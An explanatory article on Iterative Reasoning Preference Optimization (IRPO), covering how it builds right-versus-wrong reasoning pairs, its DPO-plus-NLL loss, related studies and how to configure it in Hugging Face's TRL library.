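# Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO): training language models on their own correct and incorrect reasoning

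## Building the training pairs, round by round

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO) trains a language model to reason better, using problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to write the solutions that reached the correct answer and less likely to write those that did not. The improved model then attempts the same problems again. Pang, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). Their paper shortens the name to "Iterative RPO", while their conference slides use "IRPO".

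A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, such as the lines of arithmetic in a word problem. The simplest way to improve it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good example responses but doesn't use bad ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both by learning from preference pairs, each made up of a winning and a losing response to the same prompt. It widens the gap in probability between the winner and the loser relative to a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. DPO doesn't need a separate model to score responses.

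By early 2024 several groups were running DPO in a loop, with each new model supplying the responses for the next set of pairs. This made models better at following general instructions but did little for their reasoning. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and grade them itself, then paired the best with the worst. Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. Accuracy fell from 60.27% to 59.29% to 57.70% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and from 57.51% to 54.51% to 53.13% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Another benchmark showed a small gain in math, code and reasoning, from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10. Yuan and colleagues suspected that reasoning improved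 so little because their prompts came from a general chat dataset with few reasoning problems.

Reasoning researchers had also trained models in a loop. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model answer questions with written reasoning, fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. The model learned nothing from the failed attempts themselves, because SFT can only train it to imitate. IRPO combines STaR's check on the final answer with DPO, so that the model learns from the failures as well.

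### The procedure

IRPO starts from a model M₀ and a fixed set of problems with correct answers. In the experiments, M₀ is the chat version of Llama 2 70B. The paper calls each round an iteration.

1. The current model writes N solutions to every problem, each a chain of thought followed by a final answer.
2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known one. An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
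3. For each problem, the solutions that scored 1 form a list of winners and those that scored 0 form a list of losers.
4. The program walks down both lists in parallel, pairing as it goes, until it has K pairs. If it reaches the end of a list, it starts that list again from the top.
5. Training on the pairs from all the problems produces the next model. It begins from the current model, which also serves as the frozen reference, and the loss adds to DPO a term that raises the probability of the winners.

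The new model then writes new solutions to the same problems. Pang and colleagues do not carry over pairs from earlier rounds, though they think it might help. Their loop is simpler than the self-rewarding one, which generates new prompts every round and requires the model to act as judge. IRPO trains each model from the previous one, whereas Zelikman and colleagues restarted STaR from the original model each time to avoid overfitting.

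Suppose the model writes 30 solutions to a problem, 27 right and 3 wrong, and K is 10. The first three pairs match winners 1, 2 and 3 with losers 1, 2 and 3. The losers are then reused in the same order, so winner 4 is paired with loser 1, winner 5 with loser 2, and so on until winner 10 is paired with loser 1. Ten winners appear once each and seventeen never appear. Loser 1 appears four times, and losers 2 and 3 appear three times each. If 3 solutions were right and 27 wrong, the winners would be reused instead. Either way, the problem yields ten pairs, as many as one the model gets right half the time.

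If all 30 solutions are right, there is no loser, and the problem drops out of that round. If all 30 are wrong, a GSM8K problem still gives ten pairs, because Pang and colleagues add the human-written solution that comes with every GSM8K problem to the winners. All ten pairs share that winner, and each has a different loser. ARC has no written solutions, so its hardest questions contribute no pairs until the model produces a right answer.

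### Settings, and a shrinking supply of mistakes

Pang and colleagues ran the procedure on GSM8K, on ARC and on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K's.

| | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Solutions per problem (N) | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Pairs per problem (K) | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Sampling temperature by round | 0.8, 0.8, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.3 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |
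| Pairs for training | 55,000–60,000 each round | 20,000, then 11,000, then 5,000 | about 75,000 each round |
| Maximum training steps per round | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The model is prompted to reason step by step and give its answer on the last line in a fixed format, so that the program can find it. For MATH, the prompt also includes four worked examples, because the model needed them to format its answers properly. Training excludes solutions too long for the model's context window and, for GSM8K, uses a random sample of about 60,000 pairs.

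The learning rate was 7e-7 and the batch size was 16. For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues held out 1,000 training problems, trained on the rest, and used the held-out problems to pick the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). They then retrained on all the problems for the number of steps that had worked best. For ARC, they tuned on the dataset's own development set. Sampling ran on one machine with eight V100 GPUs, and training ran on eight machines with eight A100s each.

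The row of temperatures shows that Pang and colleagues raised the temperature in later rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. Temperature sets how random the choice of each word is, and a higher value gives more varied and more error-prone text. Each pair needs a wrong solution as its loser, and the model makes fewer mistakes as it improves. On ARC the number of pairs still fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000, because for many questions the model no longer produced any wrong answers. If every usable question gave its full twenty pairs, about 1,000 questions were used in the first round and only 250 in the third. A third round that ran to its limit of 4,000 steps would have gone over its 5,000 pairs nearly thirteen times.

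Raising the temperature can make the training data worse. In earlier work, Zelikman and colleagues sampled at 0.5 or 0.7 to collect more data, but the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those solutions gave consistently worse models. IRPO has more reason to sample at high temperature, since it can also train on the incorrect solutions. But the winning solutions in its later rounds come from the same high-temperature sampling, and nobody checks the reasoning behind their answers.

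### Right answers from flawed reasoning

The score in step 2 depends only on the final answer, which introduces label noise. A solution that makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer goes into the list of winners, and training makes the mistake more likely along with the rest of the solution.

ARC is the most exposed of the three datasets to lucky guesses. A model that guessed blindly would get about 7.5 of its 30 solutions right on a question with four options, and about 10 right on the ARC questions that have three. With four options, its chance of getting none right is roughly 1 in 5,600, so a question the model knows nothing about would almost always produce a full set of twenty pairs, with winners and losers that differ only by luck. Zelikman and colleagues had the same difficulty with five-option questions and called filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem.

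Numerical answers are much harder to guess, but some winners still contain flawed reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K in the manner of STaR and had people read its right-answer solutions line by line. The readers found a serious mistake in 19.8% of them, or 12.1% when training started from a model that had first learned from human-written solutions. The readers often disagreed, and the plausible ranges (7.9 to 31.7% and 4.6 to 19.6%) overlap a good deal. These solutions had also been selected by majority vote at test time, so the figures give only a rough idea of the noise in IRPO's own lists.

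In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes in solutions that reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning. The solutions came from a small model trained only on answer checks. Some divided by a quantity without checking whether it could be zero, and some tested a rule on a few cases and declared it general. One of the paper's illustrations is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In what the paper calls miracle steps, the correct answer appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it. For 83% of the problems with miracle steps, the correct answer was among the model's top 64 guesses when it had to answer without reasoning, compared with 63% for the other kinds of mistake. This suggests that the model partly remembered the answers. Stronger models of 2025 also reached correct answers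 through unsound reasoning. On 32 problems chosen for being prone to this, it happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

Having another model screen the winners was not a reliable remedy when IRPO appeared. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that even GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was poor at spotting flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

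Pang and colleagues acknowledge the guessing problem, but argue that the method seems robust to the noise because accuracy on ARC still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%. This is a fair claim about answers, since the model did not train on the test questions and pure noise would not have produced the gain. The gain is much weaker evidence about the reasoning, because the test uses the same check of final answers as the training.

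The reasoning should arguably improve too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more likely on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Their theorem is about online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns continuously from its newest outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to IRPO's lists of winners and losers. Suppose that on a four-option question, sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 25% of the time. If half of the 30 solutions are sound, then about 78% of the winners are sound, compared with only 12% of the losers. If just 3 of the 30 are sound, those shares fall to about 29% and 1.5%. The pairs still favor sound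 reasoning, but most of the solutions the model learns to imitate are unsound.

That proviso is essential, and it can fail. If a model can recall the answer or reach it by a shortcut, unsound reasoning succeeds about as often as sound reasoning, and the pairs no longer distinguish the two. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) saw something like this in a 3-billion-parameter model after online reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut the chain of thought short at successive points to see whether the model's answer changed, and asked a second model whether the reasoning alone was enough to determine the answer. Training generally raised accuracy, but the reasoning came to matter less to the answer on 19 tasks and became less sufficient on 17. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a model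 trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well.

These experiments didn't use IRPO, but they make it unsafe to read the ARC result as proof of better reasoning. Yu and colleagues also found that a little SFT on good reasoning beforehand raised both measures substantially, which fits the lower error rate that Uesato and colleagues saw after the same kind of start. IRPO does something slightly similar on GSM8K by including a human solution among the winners, but not on ARC, where lucky guesses are most common.

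### Losers made to order

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025) build preference pairs by taking the winners from datasets with human-written reasoning and creating the losers artificially, rather than using the model's own successes and failures. Each pair covers one step. The prompt is a problem plus the first few steps of its solution, the winner is the true next step, and the loser is a bad one. They create the loser in one of two ways. The simpler way is to replace every digit in the true step with a random digit. The other is to have a weaker model write the next step and then scramble its digits too, because a weak model sometimes gets the step right.

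They trained Falcon2-11B first with SFT on the GSM8K solutions and then with DPO on the pairs. With scrambled digits in the losers, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.66% to 58.91%, compared with 55.43% after SFT alone. Using three losers for each winner raised it to 59.29%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose from 31.50% to 35.04%, and to 37.40% when the pairs came from AQuA's own training set. Accuracy on ARC barely changed. It was about 76% with scrambled digits and 77.70% with the best mixture of losers. Losers from the weaker models improved math accuracy less than scrambled digits did, and those from the smallest model, Gemma-2B, slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K from its starting point.

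These gains are smaller than IRPO's, but the models, their sizes and the test prompts all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which source of losers is better. Scrambling digits can always produce losers, however good the model becomes, and a winner written by a person is unlikely to have reached the right answer by luck. But a random digit is seldom the mistake the model would have made, whereas every IRPO loser from the current round comes from the model itself. Lahlou and colleagues also need a written solution for every training problem, while IRPO needs only the answer, which is why it could train on ARC.

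## The loss, and why it needs a second term

Once a round's pairs are ready, training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the winner and loser of each pair. IRPO's loss is the DPO loss plus a second term, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the winner, which falls as the winner becomes more likely. Pang and colleagues call this term crucial. In their first round it added 11 points of accuracy on GSM8K but only 2 on ARC, and later findings differ on how much it matters.

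### The formula

A language model gives each possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The product is minute for a long response, so the formula uses its logarithm, the log-probability. This is never above zero, and closer to zero means more likely. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss in the third version of the paper is:

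loss = −log σ(margin) − α · log M(w) / |w|

margin = β · ( (log M(w) − log Mₜ(w)) − (log M(l) − log Mₜ(l)) )

- M is the model in training, and log M(w) is the log-probability it gives to the whole winner, chain of thought and final answer together.
- Mₜ is the reference model, the one from the previous round.
- β (beta) scales the changes in log-probability since that model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
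- |w| is the winner's length in tokens, so the second term is an average per token.
- α (alpha) is the weight of the second term. The paper's first version put it elsewhere in the formula.

The part with σ is the ordinary DPO loss, which depends only on the margin. The margin grows when the winner becomes more likely, but it also grows when both responses become less likely and the loser falls further. Suppose β is 0.1, the winner has 100 tokens, and the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −70. The table compares two models that training might produce.

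| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's log-probability | −60 | −80 | −50 |
| Loser's log-probability | −70 | −120 | −90 |
| Margin | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| NLL term | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total with α = 1 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Model B is about 22,000 times more likely than the reference model to write the winner, and model A is almost 500 million times less likely. The DPO loss is the same for both, but the NLL term favors B. The NLL term doesn't rule A out, because A's total loss is still well below the starting value.

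### When each term is stronger

The size of each loss term's derivative with respect to the winner's log-probability measures how strongly that term raises it. For the DPO term this is β(1 − σ(margin)), which shrinks as the margin grows, while for the NLL term it is α/|w|, which stays constant.

With β at 0.1, α at 1 and a winner of 100 tokens, the DPO pull starts at 0.05 and the NLL pull is 0.01. They are equal when 1 − σ(margin) is 0.1, at a margin of about 2.2. At a margin of 3, the DPO pull is about 0.005, half the NLL pull. The NLL pull is divided by |w|, so it is weaker for longer winners. With a 400-token winner, it exceeds the DPO pull only above a margin of about 3.7, and with a winner shorter than 20 tokens, it is stronger from the start. For solutions of ordinary length, then, DPO dominates early, and the NLL term dominates once the model separates a pair well.

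### What the term added in the first round

Pang and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same first-round pairs with and without the NLL term. They also tried SFT on the winners, alone and as a first stage before DPO. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the winners | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
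| DPO alone | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the winners, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

The combined loss did best on all three datasets, but how much each term contributed varied. On MATH, DPO alone didn't help. SFT on the winners produced most of the gain, and the losers added less than a point. On ARC, DPO alone produced 5 of the 7 points gained. The other 2 points are about 23 of the 1,172 test questions, so chance could account for much of this gap. GSM8K is the clearest case for using both terms, because the combined loss gained 17.5 points, more than the sum of the gains from SFT alone and DPO alone.

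Running SFT before DPO did not make up for leaving out the NLL term. It made DPO's results slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH and slightly better on ARC. With the combined loss, SFT made no difference on GSM8K, where the first round of IRPO reached 73.1% with or without it.

Pang and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of winners and losers during training. On GSM8K, DPO alone made the winners less likely, especially after SFT, while adding the NLL term made them more likely. The gap between winners and losers widened in every case. SFT on only the winners raised the log-probabilities of the losers almost as much as those of the winners, which may be why it performed worse than the combined loss.

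The paper suggests that the falling probability of the winners may explain DPO's poor accuracy. This explanation fits the other two datasets, MATH and ARC, less well. The winners' log-probability barely rose on either dataset under DPO alone, yet DPO gained 5 points on ARC and nothing on MATH. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found that raising the likelihood of preferred responses did not consistently raise win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

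### Why winners become less likely

It is odd that winners should fall at all, because DPO's direct pull on the winner is always upward. The reason is that DPO pushes the loser down just as hard, and both pushes change the same model weights. Let g(w) be the gradient of the winner's log-probability, meaning the list of its sensitivities to every weight, and let g(l) be the same for the loser. In plain gradient descent on one pair, a small step changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to:

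β(1 − σ(margin)) · ( |g(w)|² − g(w)·g(l) ) + (α/|w|) · |g(w)|²

The product g(w)·g(l) measures how much a change that raises the winner also raises the loser. If this overlap exceeds |g(w)|², pushing the loser down lowers the winner's likelihood more than pushing the winner up raises it, so DPO alone makes the winner less likely. The NLL term always raises the winner's likelihood. With the values used above, the combined loss keeps the winner rising as long as the overlap is less than 1.2 times |g(w)|² at the start of training, or 3.1 times at a margin of 3.

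In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived a similar condition using the model's internal representations of the two responses instead of the gradients. The more similar the representations, the more the winner's log-probability tends to fall. They tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs that varied in similarity. Training on the most similar pairs sharply lowered the winners' log-probability, while training on the least similar raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the fall.

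The effect appears even with one prompt and one-token responses. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on one prompt at a time, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. The lost probability can go to a harmless variant, such as the same word with a space before it, but it can also go to the opposite answer. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

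In IRPO, the same model wrote most of the winners and losers, and two attempts at one problem can share much of their text. The SFT curves are direct evidence of this overlap, because training on winners alone also raised the probability of the losers. That could happen only if the changes that make winners more likely also make losers more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes two other explanations. One starts from the mathematical fact that no model can give the reference model's own responses a higher average log-probability than the reference model does. Some researchers conclude that DPO must lower the winners' log-probability, but IRPO's winners are only the correct part of the reference model's output, so their log-probability can rise if the losers' falls. After SFT on the winners, however, the reference model already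 writes text much like them, so their log-probability has little room to rise. This fits the steeper fall that Pang and colleagues saw in those runs.

The other explanation is a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model. For a reasoning problem, this would help only if that response were correct.

### A theoretical reason for the term

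Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derived the same kind of loss from theory. They start from the premise that a limited set of comparisons provides little information about responses unlike those in the set. A model can drift toward such a response because the data contains no evidence against it.

Their example has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when b has probability zero, whatever the probability of a. A model that splits its output evenly between a and c therefore has the same loss as one that always gives a. Adding an SFT term on the winning response breaks the tie in favor of a. Changing β would not break the tie, because for any given pair β changes the size of the DPO gradient but not its direction.

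The general argument is deliberately pessimistic. For each candidate model, Liu and colleagues imagine an adversary who chooses how to score responses. The adversary tries to make the candidate look bad compared with some baseline, but is penalized for scores that fit the comparisons poorly. The goal is to find the model that does best under these hostile scores. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, this amounts to minimizing the DPO loss plus a weighted SFT loss on the baseline's responses. If the baseline's responses are the winners in the dataset, the SFT loss is an NLL term on the winners. They also prove that with N comparisons, the resulting model's shortfall against any model that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

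The proof gives a good reason to include a term like this, but it covers only one fixed dataset and leaves repeated rounds to future work. IRPO's repeated rounds also protect against a response like c. If a bad solution gains probability in one round, the model will probably write it in the next, and it will then be added to the list of losers.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version that gives the SFT term a weight of 0.2 and, like IRPO, averages it over tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on general preference data and tested it without a chain of thought. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO alone and 45.4% for the starting model. The term made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge (49.8%, compared with 50.0% for DPO alone), but it added 3.4 points on ARC's easier questions. Accuracy improved more on math than on the hard science questions,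 as it did in Pang and colleagues' results.

### Studies that found it weak, harmful or second best

Razin and colleagues compared adding an SFT term with removing the pairs that cause the problem. They trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that the models had written. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and DPO made the models less safe. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding the SFT term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusals more.

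This is not conclusive for IRPO. Razin and colleagues traced most of the damage to pairs in which both responses were of the same type, whereas IRPO always pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Strict filtering would also leave little training data, since 5% of the pairs in the third ARC round is only 250.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the NLL term can dominate training and move the model far from its reference. They calculate that its pull on the winner is at least ten times DPO's at the common setting of β = 0.1 and α = 1. But their formula does not divide the term by the winner's length, as IRPO does. With that division, the NLL pull on a 100-token winner is a fifth of DPO's at the start of training.

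The concern about late training still applies, because the NLL term keeps pushing up the winners' probability throughout training. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of a preference dataset, DPO with NLL drove that probability toward 100%. Both DPO with NLL and DPO alone moved the model far from the reference. IRPO's third ARC round may also repeat its data, much less than in that experiment but enough that the model could overfit.

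Their accuracy results are less worrying. After training on a reasoning dataset, the same small model scored 26.91% on GSM8K with the NLL term and 27.45% without it, a difference of about seven problems, with one run of each. The term helped slightly on an instruction-following test. Their own method, which limits how much lowering the loser's probability can reduce the loss, reached 29.95% on GSM8K without an NLL term.

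A later study from Meta suggests that DPO can improve math without the NLL term. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), including three people who worked on IRPO, trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of right and wrong solutions using a DPO loss with no NLL term. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% when all the solutions came from the starting model, and to 58.9% when the model writing the solutions was updated every 100 training steps. These figures don't show how much an NLL term would have added. In IRPO's first MATH round, by contrast, DPO alone gained nothing. The later model started out much better at math, and with frequent updates, a wrong solution that the model had begun to favor would be used as a rejected example sooner.

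The two terms can also conflict. *LookAlike* (2025) trained models to write plausible wrong options for multiple-choice math questions, and attributes poor results from the joint loss to conflicts between the two terms' gradients. Alternating between SFT and DPO gave more consistent output on that task.

### Choosing α and β

Pang and colleagues tried α at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 while training the first GSM8K model, and then used 1 in all their experiments. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and used 0.1 on GSM8K. The paper doesn't give the accuracy at the other values, so it shows little about how sensitive the method is to α or β.

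α and β together determine when the NLL term becomes dominant, and a larger β makes this happen after a smaller change in the model. With α at 1 and a 100-token winner, raising β from 0.1 to 1 moves the point where the two terms are equal from a margin of 2.2 to one of 4.6. But the margin is multiplied by β, so the winner reaches that point after gaining 4.6 on the loser in log-probability instead of 22.

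Meta gave the NLL term a smaller weight in training its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, and says the term helped preserve the format of responses and kept the winners' log-probability from falling. Responses in the preference data averaged 284 tokens, so if Meta averaged the term over tokens as IRPO does, its gradient on the winner's log-probability would exceed DPO's only above a margin of about 5. Meta also discarded pairs whose responses were too similar in quality, which may have removed some of the pairs most likely to lower the winners' log-probability.

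Llama 3's pairs came from human comparisons of responses by two different models. Pang and colleagues had warned that the value of the NLL term is unclear for text from other models, because the winners and losers in their own experiments were all reasonably likely under the model being trained. Liu and colleagues measured a gain on GSM8K, which is some evidence that the term can help with such data too.

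The warning also applies to part of IRPO's data. Some of the GSM8K winners are human-written solutions, which seem to differ from what the model writes, since SFT on human solutions barely raised the log-probability of the model's own correct ones. Pang and colleagues report no run without the human solutions, so it is hard to say how much of the term's 11-point benefit on GSM8K depends on them.

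Other papers have chosen very different weights. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), about an 8-billion-parameter model that critiques and judges other models' responses, tried the IRPO loss with α at 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. For general chat, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results on AlpacaEval 2.0 at 0.03. Its formula doesn't divide the NLL by response length, but at a weight of 0.5 the two loss terms were about equal at the start of training. That implies an NLL of roughly 1.4, far too small for the total over a whole chat response, so the code probably averaged over tokens. If so, the best weight for chat was about a thirtieth of IRPO's.

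## Setting it up in TRL, and telling it from other methods called RPO

TRL, an open-source Python library from Hugging Face, can train a model with the IRPO loss. Its `DPOTrainer` runs DPO on a model and a set of preference pairs, and one setting adds the NLL term. Hugging Face has since renamed that setting and changed what its number means. The same α can therefore train a model very differently depending on the version of TRL and on which version of the paper α came from.

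### Two versions of the formula

The first version of the paper put α on the DPO term. By the third version, Pang and colleagues had moved it to the NLL term and stopped counting the prompt:

version 1: loss = NLL of prompt and winner + α · DPO loss

version 3: loss = DPO loss + α · NLL of winner

If we ignore the prompt, dividing the first formula by α gives the DPO loss plus 1/α times the NLL. An α of 0.5 in version 1 is therefore equivalent to an α of 2 in version 3, except that version 1's loss is half as large. This difference matters little with AdamW, the optimizer Pang and colleagues used, because AdamW rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. It can matter if the software also caps the gradient, as TRL does by default.

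The tuning ranges follow the same rule. Version 1 lists 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and version 3 lists their reciprocals, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so Pang and colleagues probably described the same runs in new notation. They chose 1, the only value that gives the two terms the same relative weight in both versions.

Version 1 also includes the prompt in the NLL term, and divides by the combined length of the prompt and the winner. For a 100-token winner, the term's weight on the winner is half what it would be in version 3 if the prompt is 100 tokens long, and a tenth if the prompt contains worked examples and is 900 tokens long. The rest of the term trains the model to predict the prompt, which is not the purpose of the method.

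### From `rpo_alpha` to a list of losses

TRL added the IRPO loss to `DPOTrainer` in mid-2024, with a setting called `rpo_alpha`. NewReleases' *v0.9.3 RLOO / PPOv2 Trainer, RM Visualization*, a copy of the release notes, lists Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization among the trainer's new losses. The 0.9.4 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes the combined loss as an SFT loss on the winning responses plus a weighted DPO loss, which matches version 1 of the IRPO paper.

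TRL 0.10, released around the end of August 2024, reversed this. The release notes copied by NewReleases include the entry "[RPO] use loss from v3 of paper". The entry is in a long list of changes and not among the highlights, so a user could easily have upgraded without noticing. With `rpo_alpha=0.2`, the SFT loss had five times the weight of the DPO loss before the change and one fifth of it afterwards.

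The same notes also list a fix that adds an `ignore_index` to the NLL calculation, specifying which positions in the text to skip. PyTorch, which TRL is built on, already skips positions labeled −100 by default, and TRL used that label for padding, so the fix probably affected only users who had chosen a different label.

Hugging Face later replaced `rpo_alpha` with a general way of combining losses, in which users list the losses they want and give each a weight. A later edition of its *DPO Trainer* describes a DPO loss plus a weighted SFT loss, and lists `rpo_alpha` as deprecated, with removal scheduled for version 0.29.0.

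| TRL version | Setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9.3 to 0.9.6 | `rpo_alpha=a` | SFT + a · DPO |
| 0.10 until removal in 0.29 | `rpo_alpha=a` | DPO + a · SFT |
| Current | `loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"]`, `loss_weights=[1.0, a]` | DPO + a · SFT |

In the current setting, TRL calls the ordinary DPO loss "sigmoid", after the function σ. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for published methods, gives both losses a weight of 1.0 for IRPO. The same mechanism can combine other losses. For example, Mixed Preference Optimization, a method for models that reason about images, uses DPO at 0.8, a second preference loss at 0.2 and SFT at 1.0.

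The removal also affected software built on TRL. In a March 2026 change to Axolotl, another training tool, the contributor BrownianNotion (2026) noted that its RPO option no longer worked with TRL 0.29 or later. The change added `dpo_loss_type` and `dpo_loss_weights`, which pass the new lists to TRL. The library ms-swift still uses the old name, `rpo_alpha`. Its documentation, by Swift, describes the parameter as mixing in a proportion of SFT loss to make training more stable, so a larger value means more SFT, as in version 3 of the paper. It also recommends SFT on the winners before DPO, a step that made no difference to IRPO's first-round accuracy on GSM8K.

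### A current configuration

The outline below uses the paper's GSM8K settings and TRL's options as of August 2026, when the latest stable version was 1.10.0. Hugging Face notes that TRL does not automate the loop, so the user has to write `sample_solutions` and `make_pairs`, which sample solutions, check their answers and form the pairs.

```python
from trl import DPOConfig, DPOTrainer

model = "path/to/starting-model"
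temperatures = [0.8, 0.8, 1.3, 1.3]

for t, temp in enumerate(temperatures, start=1):
    solutions = sample_solutions(model, problems, n=30, temperature=temp)
    pairs = make_pairs(solutions, answers, k=10)

    args = DPOConfig(
        output_dir=f"round-{t}",
        loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"],
        loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0],        # DPO, then alpha
        beta=0.1,
        learning_rate=7e-7,
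        per_device_train_batch_size=2,  # 16 pairs per step on 8 GPUs
        max_steps=5000,
        max_length=None,                # remove overlong pairs first
    )
    trainer = DPOTrainer(model=model, args=args, train_dataset=pairs)
    trainer.train()

    model = f"round-{t}/final"
    trainer.save_model(model)
```

Each pair has a `prompt`, a `chosen` response (the winner) and a `rejected` response (the loser). It is easier to run sampling and training as separate programs, because a training program on eight GPUs normally runs as eight copies, and each would repeat the sampling.

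The outline leaves out the steps of choosing a checkpoint and then retraining. TRL saves a checkpoint every 500 steps by default, which gives ten to choose from.

Some of TRL's defaults differ from the paper's settings. Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page lists a learning rate of 1e-6 and three passes over the data. With 60,000 pairs and a batch size of 16, three passes take 11,250 steps, more than twice the paper's limit. The default β is 0.1, as in the paper. The default loss is DPO alone, so a script that omits `loss_type` runs without error but leaves out the NLL term.

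Memory is another constraint. By default, TRL loads a model specified by its path at 32-bit precision, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 280 gigabytes. The reference model needs its own copy. Setting `precompute_ref_log_probs=True` avoids keeping that copy in memory during training by calculating all the reference log-probabilities beforehand. This suits IRPO because its reference model stays frozen for the whole round. The Liger kernel also saves memory, but it can't run this configuration because it accepts only one loss at a time.

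### What can go wrong

IRPO uses the previous round's model as the reference for each new round. If the user doesn't supply a reference, TRL uses the model as it was at the start of that round, which is correct as long as each round starts from the last round's saved model. Supplying the original model every time would be a different method. Suppose earlier rounds have already raised a winner's log-probability by 20 relative to a loser's. With the original model as the reference and β at 0.1, the margin for that pair would start at 2 instead of 0, and the weight on its DPO gradient would start at about 0.012 instead of 0.05.

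Adapters make this mistake easy to miss. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed, which saves a lot of memory. In older versions of TRL, if the user didn't specify a reference model, the trainer switched off the adapter and used the original model as the reference. That was right in the first round, but if the user continued training the same adapter in the second round, the reference was still the original model.

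Hugging Face described three ways around this:

- Load two full copies of the model, each with the adapter. This works but uses a lot of memory.
- Merge the adapter into the model after each round and start a new one. The model underneath is then the previous round's model.
- Load the adapter twice under different names, train one copy and use the other as the reference.

Merging is harder if the model has been compressed to 4-bit precision. The recommended procedure is to decompress it, merge the adapter, and either compress the result again or accept the higher memory use. The documentation no longer lists the settings for naming two adapters. It says that the default reference is the model before training and that users can continue training an existing adapter.

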